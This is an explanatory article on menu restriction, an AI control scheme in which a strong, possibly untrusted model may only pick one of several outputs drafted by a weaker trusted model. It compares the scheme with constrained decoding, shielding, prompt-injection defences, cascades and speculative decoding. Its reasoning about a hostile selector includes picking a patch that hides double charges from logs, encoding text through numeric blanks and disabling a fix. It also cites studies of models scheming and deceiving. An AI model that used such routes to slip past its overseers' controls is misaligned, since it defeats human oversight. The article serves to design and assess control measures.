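# Restricting a strong AI model to a menu written by a weaker, trusted one

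## What is menu restriction, and why would anyone use it?

Menu restriction is a way of using a strong AI model without letting it write anything. A weaker model that the operators trust, called the *proposer*, drafts a short list of n possible outputs, called the *menu*. The strong model, called the *selector*, reads the menu and picks one item. Ordinary software then carries out that item exactly as the proposer wrote it.

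Menu restriction is one of a family of safety measures that limit what an AI system can do, whatever its motives. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats shaping an AI's motives and controlling its options as separate projects. He compares oversight to the guards in a prison and more static restrictions to the bars. A menu is closer to the bars. For Carlsmith, the central difficulty is that an advanced AI might follow a harmful strategy that people could neither have thought of beforehand nor recognise while it was under way. People who review a strong model's code face this difficulty directly, because they have to spot anything the model has hidden in it. With a menu, the strong model writes no code and only returns a number. A number from 1 to 8 carries three bits of information, so the scheme is close to an older proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle,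 which is an AI confined to very short answers.

Developers of strong models have reservations about their safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and says the model sometimes takes worrying actions to get round obstacles in a task. By August, the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

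OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) also pairs a weak model with a strong one, but it uses the weak model to train the strong one. A model at the level of GPT-2 supplied training labels for GPT-4, which then typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The strong model still answers in its own words after this training. Menu restriction instead leaves the strong model unchanged and limits it to choosing from options the weaker model wrote.

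### How one model gives eight answers

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same request can therefore yield different answers. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software choose less likely tokens more often. *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), a benchmark in which models turn written puzzles into formal constraints, raises the temperature and generates several answers to each puzzle because a more varied set is more likely to include a correct one.

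If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a batch of n tries contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fixes a given bug one time in five would have an 83% chance of fixing it at least once in eight tries. The probability that a menu contains at least one good option is called *coverage*, and benchmark writers also call it pass@n.

*GuidedSampling* (2025) points out that a model given enough tries will almost certainly produce any answer to which it assigns some probability. But real samples are less varied than this suggests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 100 candidate solutions from the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used only 2.75 different concepts on average. A menu of eight options may well contain only two distinct ideas, worded differently.

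### One round

Suppose a billing program sometimes charges a customer twice. When the payment service is slow to reply, the program stops waiting and sends the charge again, even though the first charge went through. The proposer receives the bug report and the code, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It does this eight times, each time without seeing its other attempts, and the software numbers the patches.

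Patches 1 and 4 make the program wait longer before it tries again, so double charges become rarer. Patches 2, 3 and 8 stop it from trying again, and some payments never arrive. Patch 5 only hides the error message, so the double charges continue but no longer appear in the logs. Patch 6 fixes the bug by giving each payment an identifier and checking it before charging. Patch 7 does the same but keeps the identifiers in temporary memory, and loses them whenever the program restarts.

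The selector reads the bug report, the code and all eight patches. It can reason about them for as long as the operators allow, but it can output only a number from 1 to 8. It answers 6, and the software applies patch 6. If the selector noticed a neater repair, or another bug two lines down, it has no way to pass that on.

A *hostile selector* is one that, by assumption, picks the most harmful option available. Here it would answer 5. The assumption helps us find the worst possible outcome, even if the strong model isn't really hostile. The scheme is attractive because the worst outcome in this round is a patch that an honest but rather poor programmer might have written.

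One experiment has tested something close to the proposer's half of this example. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, write eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which hidden tests decide whether a patch works. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight patches passed on 79.0%. Nano then picked one patch per task without seeing the hidden tests, judging the patches singly and then in pairs, and its pick passed on 76.4%. Because the selector was also weak, these results don't directly show how well a strong one would do.

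Real tries cover far fewer bugs than the simple formula predicts. If nano had the same 67% chance of fixing every bug, eight independent tries would cover more than 99.9% of bugs. The actual coverage of 79.0% means the chances are very uneven. Nano can fix many of these bugs almost every time, and others almost never.

### The premise about intent

The hope for menu restriction depends on two premises. The first is that every item on the menu comes from a source that does not intend harm. The second is that choosing well among the items takes more ability than the proposer has. Otherwise the proposer could choose for itself, and there would be no need to run the strong model.

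Carlsmith calls labour *trusted* if one can assume that whoever supplies it is not actively scheming to undermine the safety effort. The standard examples are human workers and very weak AI systems, among which he includes GPT-4. A proposer is trusted in this sense if operators judge it very unlikely to cause harm on purpose. Computer security uses the word differently. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. An official caught selling secret keys, for example, is trusted but not trustworthy. In Anderson's sense, a proposer is trusted once its patches run, whatever its intentions.

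Operators usually judge a model harmless in intent because it seems incapable of scheming. The 2023 essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* sets out the reasoning. A model that feigns good behaviour while waiting for a chance to do harm must understand its own situation and plan around it. Testers can therefore train a model specifically to do well on a quiz about such planning and about how its developers train and use it. A model that still fails the quiz is very unlikely to be carrying out such a plan. The test is less able to clear more capable models, so operators end up trusting their weak models but not their strong ones. The proposer is the weaker of the pair because its weakness is the evidence that it can be trusted.

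In the essay's comments, readers objected that a model trained by reinforcement learning could spread its planning over many steps, so a test of what it can work out in a single step would miss that planning. The author agreed that the argument depends on the model having no hidden working notes. Readers also objected that models learn from human writing, which is full of people concealing their aims, and so might pick up deceptive habits without working out a reason for them.

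Experiments give the incapacity argument some support, but they also show that models weak enough to be plausible proposers can deceive. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hagendorff in which an older GPT-3 model failed to deceive even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 succeeded. GPT-4 is also Carlsmith's example of a system weak enough to trust. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) had models play a game in which one could send another misleading messages. In one setting, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 chose to scheme in no more than half of the trials, but when they did, they succeeded at least 95% of the time. The defensible claim is therefore only that a plausible proposer could not keep a harmful plan going, and hidden, through long and varied use.

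Even the narrower claim is hard to establish by testing. Google DeepMind published a formal argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the tests moderately confirmed that the model did poorly on the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. A sample safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also includes an argument from inability, which its authors expect to remove from any future version.

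A proposer's incapacity can last longer than a frontier model's, because operators can keep using the same old model for years. Over that time, the capability gap between the proposer and the selector grows. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* discusses how large this gap might become. Its author expects the best trusted models of the future to be much more capable than today's, but finds it plausible that they won't be, especially if dangerous AI arrives soon.

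The other ground for trust is a record of use. Anthropic reasons that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden coherent bad goals across so much work, and that warning signs would have appeared if they had any. It admits that there could be exceptions, since someone might have poisoned the training data, or a model might have decided that it could not risk discovery and behaved well for many months. Anthropic thinks the second case very unlikely at this level of ability, because these systems have limited covert skills. The record is therefore much better evidence about a model that could not have kept up a pretence than about one that could.

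The proposer can still be unreliable. Anthropic's threat model expressly leaves out "honest mistakes", but these are the main thing a hostile selector could exploit on a menu. Such mistakes can do great damage without any covert skill. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, which sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The limits that make a model bad at conspiring also tend to make it bad at engineering, and researchers find measurable rates of flaws in model-written code even when nobody intends harm.

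### The premise about ability

Several results suggest that choosing a right answer is harder than generating one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found that with more tries a model becomes more likely to produce a right answer at least once, but the quality of the final choice stalls. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same pattern in a visual task, where a model must give the screen coordinates of a button or other element. A perfect choice among eight tries would have improved four models' scores by between 5.1 and 11.0 percentage points over their single best guess. But the right coordinates often appeared in only one or two of the eight tries, and a rule that picks the middle of the largest cluster misses them. A selector that can tell why an unusual answer is right would therefore be useful.

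The software experiment gives mixed evidence on how much a better judge would help. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues applied pairwise comparison to eight patches per bug from another model, Gemma-4-31B, the success rate rose from 56.0% for a patch picked at random to 61.0%. Since 74.8% of the menus held a working patch, a better judge could raise the rate much further. With nano's patches, by contrast, nano itself was very nearly good enough to choose from the menu it had written.

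### Three worries

The menu may not contain a good option. Of the 500 bugs in the nano experiment, 105 had no working patch among the eight on the menu, and these made up 89% of the system's remaining failures. Doubling the menu to sixteen patches covered one more bug, a gain of 0.2 points. Even a strong model that could repair such a bug unaided must choose one of the failed patches, unless the operators also permit *abstention*, which means returning no answer or passing the case to a person.

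The premise about intent holds only while the menu is the proposer's own work, which is hard to guarantee in a company that uses both models every day. The strong model may have written some of the code that the proposer reads before drafting its patches, and the strong model's earlier picks become part of the program that the proposer sees next time. A menu item could then serve the strong model's ends even though the trusted proposer wrote it.

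Finally, the pair may be little better than the weak model alone. No selector could have scored above 79.0% on nano's menus, and nano scored 76.4% when it chose for itself. Having a strong, possibly hostile model choose instead would have raised the score by at most 13 bugs out of 500.

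## How is a model held to the menu?

The simplest way to enforce a menu is to have the selector reply with a number, as in the billing example, so that it never handles the text that takes effect. The software stores the eight patches where the selector cannot edit them and shows the selector only copies. If the reply is a whole number from 1 to 8, the software applies the corresponding stored patch. It treats any other reply as no answer.

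The selector returns the number of its chosen option because a model that copies out its choice can also change it. A patch can be hundreds of lines long, and changing one character in a comparison can disable a security check. When the selector returns only a number, operators don't have to check a copy against the original.

### Asking a model to choose

A prompt that tells a model to pick from a list doesn't force it to, and models sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured how often this happens. The paper had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer multiple-choice questions about long videos, eight times per question. It then showed a second model the video, the question with all its options, and the letters from the eight tries, and asked it to pick one of those letters. The second model could still name an option that none of the eight tries had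 chosen.

Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, left the list in 0.71% to 8.96% of cases on three sets of questions. A weaker model had the highest rate, about 13%, but greater ability did not reliably lower the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two, left the list nearly twice as often as Muse on one set and less than half as often on another. On a further set, about a dozen of Muse's 1,837 replies contained no option letter.

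Many of these departures were improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the list on 4.84% of the TempCompass questions, and its score fell by 4.27 points when the researchers stopped giving it credit for those answers. Most of its outside picks must therefore have been right answers that the first model had missed in all eight tries. So even a benign selector will leave the menu when it finds a better answer, and operators can't assume it will stay inside because it behaves well in other respects.

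The study compared three ways of scoring a pick that isn't on the menu: accept it, count it as wrong, or replace it with the nearest listed candidate. Only the second suits a control measure. Accepting the pick means the selector is no longer restricted to the menu. Replacing it requires guessing which candidate the selector meant, which is risky when two patches look alike and only one works.

### Blocking every other token

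Software can also use *constrained decoding* to make it impossible for the model to pick an option outside the menu. Before drawing each token, the software works out which tokens are allowed, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose the selector gives a probability of 40% to "6", 20% to "5", 30% to "Patch" and 10% to "The" as the start of its answer. Only the digits from 1 to 8 are allowed, so the software removes the two words and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.6. This raises "6" to 67% and "5" to 33%. Patch 6 is still twice as likely as patch 5, but the selector must now answer with a number instead of starting a sentence.

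For longer outputs, the allowed tokens depend on what the model has already written. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, track this with a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each character. In their example, the machine accepts decimal numbers and the model has five tokens to choose from: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine blocks only "A". If the model then writes ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the machine also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1". If the model writes "1" instead, a decimal point can still follow, so only "A" stays blocked.

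Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step is slow, since even the early model GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf's software goes through the vocabulary once before generation and records which tokens each state allows, so at each step it only has to look up the current state. Programming languages need more than a finite-state machine, because brackets can nest to any depth. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes tools that use a parser, a program that checks code against a language's grammar, to block every token that would provably lead outside the grammar.

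Software outside the model blocks tokens after the model has computed its probabilities. A hostile selector therefore can't get around the block by arguing or planning, and the guarantee that each token is allowed depends on that software working correctly. This doesn't guarantee that the finished output is usable. A long answer may be unusable if it reaches its length limit halfway through, even if every token in it is allowed, but a one-token answer can't be cut off this way.

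### How token-by-token blocking distorts choices

Constrained decoding checks after each token that a legal ending is still possible, but it doesn't account for how likely the model was to reach one. This can change which answer the model gives.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of what it would write after A is legal, while everything it would write after B is legal. The software blocks neither A nor B, because both can lead to a legal answer, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time. When it does, the software forces it onto one of the rare legal endings.

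The faithful method would let the model write freely and keep only the legal answers. Legal answers that start with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's share would be 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Token-by-token blocking raises that share to 90%.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. Let p(t) be the model's probability for a token t, and let c(t) be the chance that the model, unrestricted after t, would produce a legal output. The correct probability of t is p(t)c(t), divided by the sum of the same product over all tokens. Token-by-token blocking replaces c(t) with 1 whenever any legal ending exists, however improbable.

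Park and colleagues observed the effect in the open model Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000.

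Letting the model write freely until it produces something legal removes the distortion, but it takes about nine tries on average in the A and B example and far more under a strict grammar. Park and colleagues' method starts with ordinary blocking and uses each sample to improve its estimates of c(t), and so approaches the correct probabilities over many samples. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead train a small model beforehand to predict c(t) from the state of the parser. On average across the grammars they tested, the fuller versions of their correction reduced a standard measure of divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five compared with plain blocking, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

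A menu suffers from this distortion if the selector has to write out its chosen patch in full while software blocks any departure from the eight originals. Suppose the selector's own patches usually begin with an import statement, and only patch 3 on the menu does. Once the selector writes the import, the software forces it to finish patch 3, regardless of how it would rate that patch. The distortion disappears if the selector answers with a one-token index and the software reads only that token. Every legal token is then a complete answer, so c(t) is 1 for each, and blocking preserves the selector's relative preferences exactly. For menus of more than nine items, letters work better than numbers, because a model may write "12" as two tokens, the first of which also begins 1, 10 and 11.

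The distortion can also affect the proposer, because operators may want to use a grammar to make sure that every patch is well-formed code. In a toy case from Özgü and colleagues, a model gives all 17 legal strings equal probability, and blocking raises the probability of one of them from 1/17 to 1/2. A proposer under such a constraint can produce patches that it would almost never write otherwise, and its past record is then less useful for predicting what will appear on the menu.

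### The effect on accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested small models with at most about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Over a mixed set of reasoning tasks, forcing answers into a fixed data format raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a second test, a model had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. It got 91.5% of entries right when the prompt only described the format, but 48.0% when software enforced it, although every entry was well formed in both cases. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as booking 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

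Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach the opposite conclusion from tests of eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They blame earlier losses on unfair comparisons, in which the constrained and unconstrained models received different prompts or had to answer in different formats. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did as well or better, and ruling out impossible answers (such as a five-letter answer where the task requires four) brought gains of up to 17.4%. They also prove that if the model's reasoning is fixed and the constraint allows the right answer, constrained decoding can't lower that answer's probability, because each rescaling step divides it by a number no greater than one.

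A difference in format doesn't obviously explain Ray's calendar result, since the model produced valid entries of the same kind both times. The enforcing software may also have dictated details that the later check ignored, such as spacing or field order, and pushed the model away from its usual output. An enforced format is less of a risk for a strong selector that returns one token than for a small model that must fill in a form. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a well-matched constraint made more difference to a model with two billion parameters than to one with 32 billion.

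Both sides favour letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. When Ray converted the calendar model's freely written answers into the required format afterwards, accuracy stayed at 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version in which the model reasons in ordinary prose until it produces a particular token, which switches on the constraint. The selector can work the same way, provided the software discards its reasoning or treats it as untrusted. If that reasoning goes into the proposer's next prompt, or to an engineer as an explanation of the choice, the selector is again writing text that has effects.

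### The order of the options

A selector that stays on the menu may still choose badly because of the order of the options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by putting the right answer in each position in turn. With one kind of prompt, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 percentage points depending on the position. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 2.2 to 8.1 points in English but reached 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

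Reasoning before choosing doesn't always reduce bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models of eight or nine billion parameters had to explain themselves before choosing. The estimated bias grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. In the video study, the weak model Phi-3.5-Vision favoured the first option only when it replied with just a letter, the kind of reply an index-only menu requires. *Selecting or Solving?* found no such preference for the first option in the more capable models.

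Small gaps in strong models may also mean that the test was too easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only in models that got roughly 60 to 95% of the questions right. Above that range, a model can answer nearly every question without falling back on position. The same paper cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters most when a model is uncertain among its top two or three choices. A menu can easily put a selector in that situation. For example, patches 6 and 7 in the billing example differ only in where they store the payment identifiers.

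Long menus make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160 and found that accuracy fell on every task, while the models increasingly picked options near the start of the list. The later an option appeared, the less likely it was to displace an early favourite. At 160 options, splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners recovered about 20 percentage points of accuracy on two of the tasks, as did asking again with the options in a different order.

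Shuffling and repeated selection are both easy to add to a menu. The software shuffles the patches, keeps a private record of the original order, and translates the selector's number back to the original numbering. It can repeat this several times and take the most frequent choice. Shuffling helps only if the selector is honest, because a hostile one reads the patches and will find the most harmful one in any position.

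### Lists of safe actions

Restricting a capable system to a list is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers often use *action masking*, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices as constrained decoding removes tokens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) back the mask with a mathematical proof and call the result a *shield*.

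To build a shield, engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for statements about time. The rule might be that a water tank never holds less than one litre, or that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. They also supply a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. It finds every situation from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those situations. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield must therefore make it brake while it still has room to stop.

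Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, which is effectively a menu. Or it can check the agent's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. In both versions, the shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation, so its lists can be long.

A shield's guarantee holds whatever learning algorithm the agent uses, which is what operators want when they don't trust the selector. But the proof requires a model of the surroundings that allows for everything the real surroundings might do. Engineers can build such a model for a water tank, but nobody has a formal rule that covers every way a software patch could do harm, so menu restriction relies on the proposer's good intent instead of a proof. The two methods can be combined. Software could remove any patch that breaks a rule it can check,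 such as a ban on editing password files, before the selector sees the menu.

### The action-selector pattern

Developers of software agents, which are language models that can operate other programs, use fixed lists for a different reason. They mainly worry about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit the damage. The strictest is the *action-selector pattern*, in which developers write a list of permitted actions in advance and the model only matches each request to an action. A customer-service assistant might be able to send customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. The model never sees the results of its actions, so an attacker can't use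 those results to steer it.

The attacker here is outside the model, whereas menu restriction guards against the model itself. The same defence applies in both cases because the list limits the harm a bad choice can do, whether the model was tricked into it or made it on purpose.

A list fixed in advance is also rigid. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and sorts files on a user's computer. With a fixed set of commands, it would be immune to injected instructions but would lose most of the flexible searching that made a language model worth using. A fixed list for a customer-service assistant likewise blocks any reasonable request its developers didn't foresee. Menu restriction tries to avoid this rigidity by having the proposer write new options for every task, but this means people can't check each option beforehand.

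### Valid answers and free-text fields

All these methods limit the form of an output, and a well-formed output can still be wrong or harmful. Willard and Louf give an example, though they don't comment on the error. They prompted a version of GPT-2 for the year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born, and allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19. The model produced 1952, although the constraint also allowed the correct year, 1928.

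Individually harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant limited to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker could still have it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The user's protection depends on what the options allow, including the order in which the model may use them, and a grammar does not check that.

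The protection weakens further if an option contains a blank for the selector to fill in. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, an assistant commits to a plan before it reads any outside data, such as looking up today's calendar and emailing it to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email, because the plan doesn't fix what the email says.

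Some designs therefore restrict the type of each blank. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a model that reads untrusted text can pass only certain types of data, such as true-or-false values, to the model that acts. It can never pass free text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) permits true-or-false values, dates, numbers within a set range, and items from a set list. If a task needs free text, such as a person's full name, the user must approve, correct or reject each answer. That check depends on the user's attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

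Typed blanks still leave room for choice. A number from 1 to a million carries about twenty bits, compared with three for the selector's usual answer. The type-directed design also allows several values at once, and a long enough list of numbers can encode any text if the program receiving it knows how to decode it.

Letting the selector fill in even one small blank can undo a careful menu. Suppose patch 6, which fixes the double charges, let the selector choose how many seconds the program keeps a record of each payment. The selector could disable the fix by entering zero, which the software would accept as a valid number. The proposer can prevent this by writing the values itself and listing each as a separate item, with one patch that keeps records for a day and another that keeps them for a month.

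## How does it differ from cascades, speculative decoding and monitoring?

Engineers often pair a weak model with a strong one, usually to save time or money. Some of these pairings resemble menu restriction because the weak model writes first and the strong model responds. They differ in which model controls the final output. Under menu restriction, a patch can enter the billing program only if the proposer writes it and the selector picks it.

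### Cascades

A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a more expensive one if the cheap model's answer looks unreliable. The test for passing it on is called the *deferral rule*. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which software computes a confidence score s(x) for the cheap model's answer to a question x. If s(x) is below a threshold τ, the question goes to the next model. The last model always returns its answer, regardless of confidence.

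The simplest score is the probability that the weaker model gave to its own answer. With a threshold of 0.8, the cascade returns an answer with a probability of 0.9. If the probability is 0.6, it sends the question to the stronger model, which writes an answer from scratch. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which simulated cascades for marking educational assessments, the large model did not receive the mark it was replacing.

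*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) popularised cascades of commercial language models. One of its cascades read financial headlines and predicted the direction of the gold price. The small model GPT-J answered first, and a separate model scored its answer from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade kept the answer. Otherwise a second model, J1-L, answered, and the cascade kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the remaining headlines. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong. With other settings, cascades matched the best single model on three datasets and cost 59% to 98% less.

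Cascades still work well with newer models. Bouchard tested them on five benchmarks with a pool of eight models and found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models rarely helped. Escalation improves an answer only if the current model is wrong and a later one is right. But a score that only tracks a question's difficulty will also escalate many questions that every model gets wrong. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adds that the savings shrink when the small model often fails, because each escalation needs a full run of the large one.

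A cascade also depends on the small model being less confident when it is wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured entropy, which is close to zero when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. In three of the four model families tested, entropy stayed below 0.001 bits, so it barely helped identify wrong answers. Agreement between several answers can be a better signal. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) cites work by Soiffer and colleagues, who escalated when a group of small models disagreed and matched a 70-billion-parameter model with 40% of its compute. The paper also notes that agreement works less well on factual questions with very short answers.

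In a cascade, the strong model can't choose which cases it receives, which is useful to operators who distrust it. But it receives the cases that the weak model found hard, and people are likely to have trouble checking those too. Nothing restricts what the strong model writes in these cases. If 15% of 10,000 patches are escalated, it writes 1,500 of them, and a single hidden flaw may be enough to do serious harm.

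Menu restriction would have the same weakness if operators asked the selector to write its own patch when the menu was poor. The method would then become a cascade in which the strong model decides when to escalate, and a hostile selector would reject every menu.

### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* makes a large model write faster. A language model normally needs one full run for each token it writes, but a large model can score several drafted tokens in a single run that takes about as long as writing one (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*). A small model therefore drafts a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at each position. Software then accepts or rejects the drafted tokens one by one, from left to right.

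Let p(x) be the small model's probability for a token x, and q(x) the large model's. The software accepts x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)), so it always keeps x if q(x) is at least p(x), and sometimes rejects it otherwise. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a new distribution. To compute that distribution, it subtracts p from q for every token, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one.

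Suppose the next token in a patch can only be "wait" or "stop". The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

- The small model drafts "wait" 80% of the time. The software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so an accepted "wait" comes up 30% of the time.
- The small model drafts "stop" 20% of the time, and the software always accepts it.
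- The software rejects the draft in the remaining 50% of cases. Here q − p is −0.5 for "wait" and 0.5 for "stop", so the replacement is always "stop".

The output is "wait" 30% of the time and "stop" 20% + 50% = 70% of the time. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, even though the small model put most of its probability on "wait".

The same is true of any two models. Accepted drafts produce each token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements add the remaining q(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), so the total is always q(x).

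Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) developed the method independently in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* and state that the guarantee holds for any draft model "without restriction". They even used a simple table of which word tends to follow which as a draft model. With a translation model of 11 billion parameters, the software accepted about 20% of the table's tokens, and translation ran 1.25 times as fast.

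A poor draft therefore slows generation but has no effect on what the large model writes. In the example above, the software accepts half of the drafted tokens. If that rate held independently at every position, a four-token draft would yield an average of (1 − 0.5⁵)/(1 − 0.5), or about 1.9 tokens, per run of the large model. A perfect draft would yield five, because the software takes one extra token from the large model whenever it accepts the whole draft. Chen and colleagues sped up Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 using drafts from a four-billion-parameter model.

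Using a trusted model to write the drafts thus provides no protection, because the software keeps its tokens only as often as the large model would have written them itself. Most of the tokens in the final text may well come from the trusted model, which could give operators false comfort. A hostile large model would be just as likely to write patch 5, which hides the double charges from the logs, as it would be without speculative decoding, and it would finish sooner.

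### Speculative cascades

Requiring a small model's draft to match the large model's output exactly can waste good drafts. In *Speculative cascades*, Narasimhan and Menon (2025) give the example of a user who asks who Buzz Aldrin is. The small model starts its answer with "Buzz", while the large model would start with "Edwin", his given name. A strict matching rule rejects the small model's draft, although both answers are correct.

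*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the requirement. The method still drafts with the small model and scores with the large one, but it uses a deferral rule to choose which model's probabilities to follow for each token. The choice of rule determines how much the small model influences the output.

One rule uses only the small model's confidence. In the earlier example, the small model's highest probability is 0.8, for "wait". If the threshold is 0.7, the software uses the small model's probabilities and picks "wait" 80% of the time; if it is 0.9, the software uses the large model's probabilities and picks "wait" 30% of the time. The large model therefore writes only where the small one is unsure, but a single token can still reverse a comparison or add a "not", which may be enough to change what a program does.

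Another rule follows the large model if its most likely token has a sufficiently higher probability than the small model's. The large model can then override the small model at any position by putting nearly all its probability on one token.

Another rule reverses the roles in the menu, so that the strong model determines the list and the weak one picks from it. The list contains the large model's top-ranked tokens. The software keeps a token drafted by the small model if it is on the list, and otherwise draws one from the large model. Suppose the list includes every token at least half as probable as the large model's top choice. If the large model gives "stop" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, the cut-off is 0.35 and only "stop" is on the list. The small model drafts "stop" 20% of the time, and the software keeps it. In the other 80% of cases, the software draws from the large model,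 so "stop" comes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the time overall. If the cut-off falls to 40% of the top choice's probability, both tokens are on the list, and the software keeps every token the small model drafts.

Speculative cascades can improve quality as well as speed. On English-to-German translation, Narasimhan and colleagues' method matched the quality of the larger of two T5 models and ran up to 1.95 times as fast, compared with 1.61 times for a loosened form of speculative decoding. With Google's Gemma models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, the approved-list rule often gave better results than the larger model alone.

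*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that such comparisons make the method look better than it is. An approved list also removes unlikely tokens, which can improve a large model's output without a small model's help. When the large model got the same benefit, it led by only 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but by 6.67 points on the much harder AIME mathematics competition. Relying on the small model's text did the most harm on the problems where the large model's ability mattered most, and menu restriction may have the same weakness.

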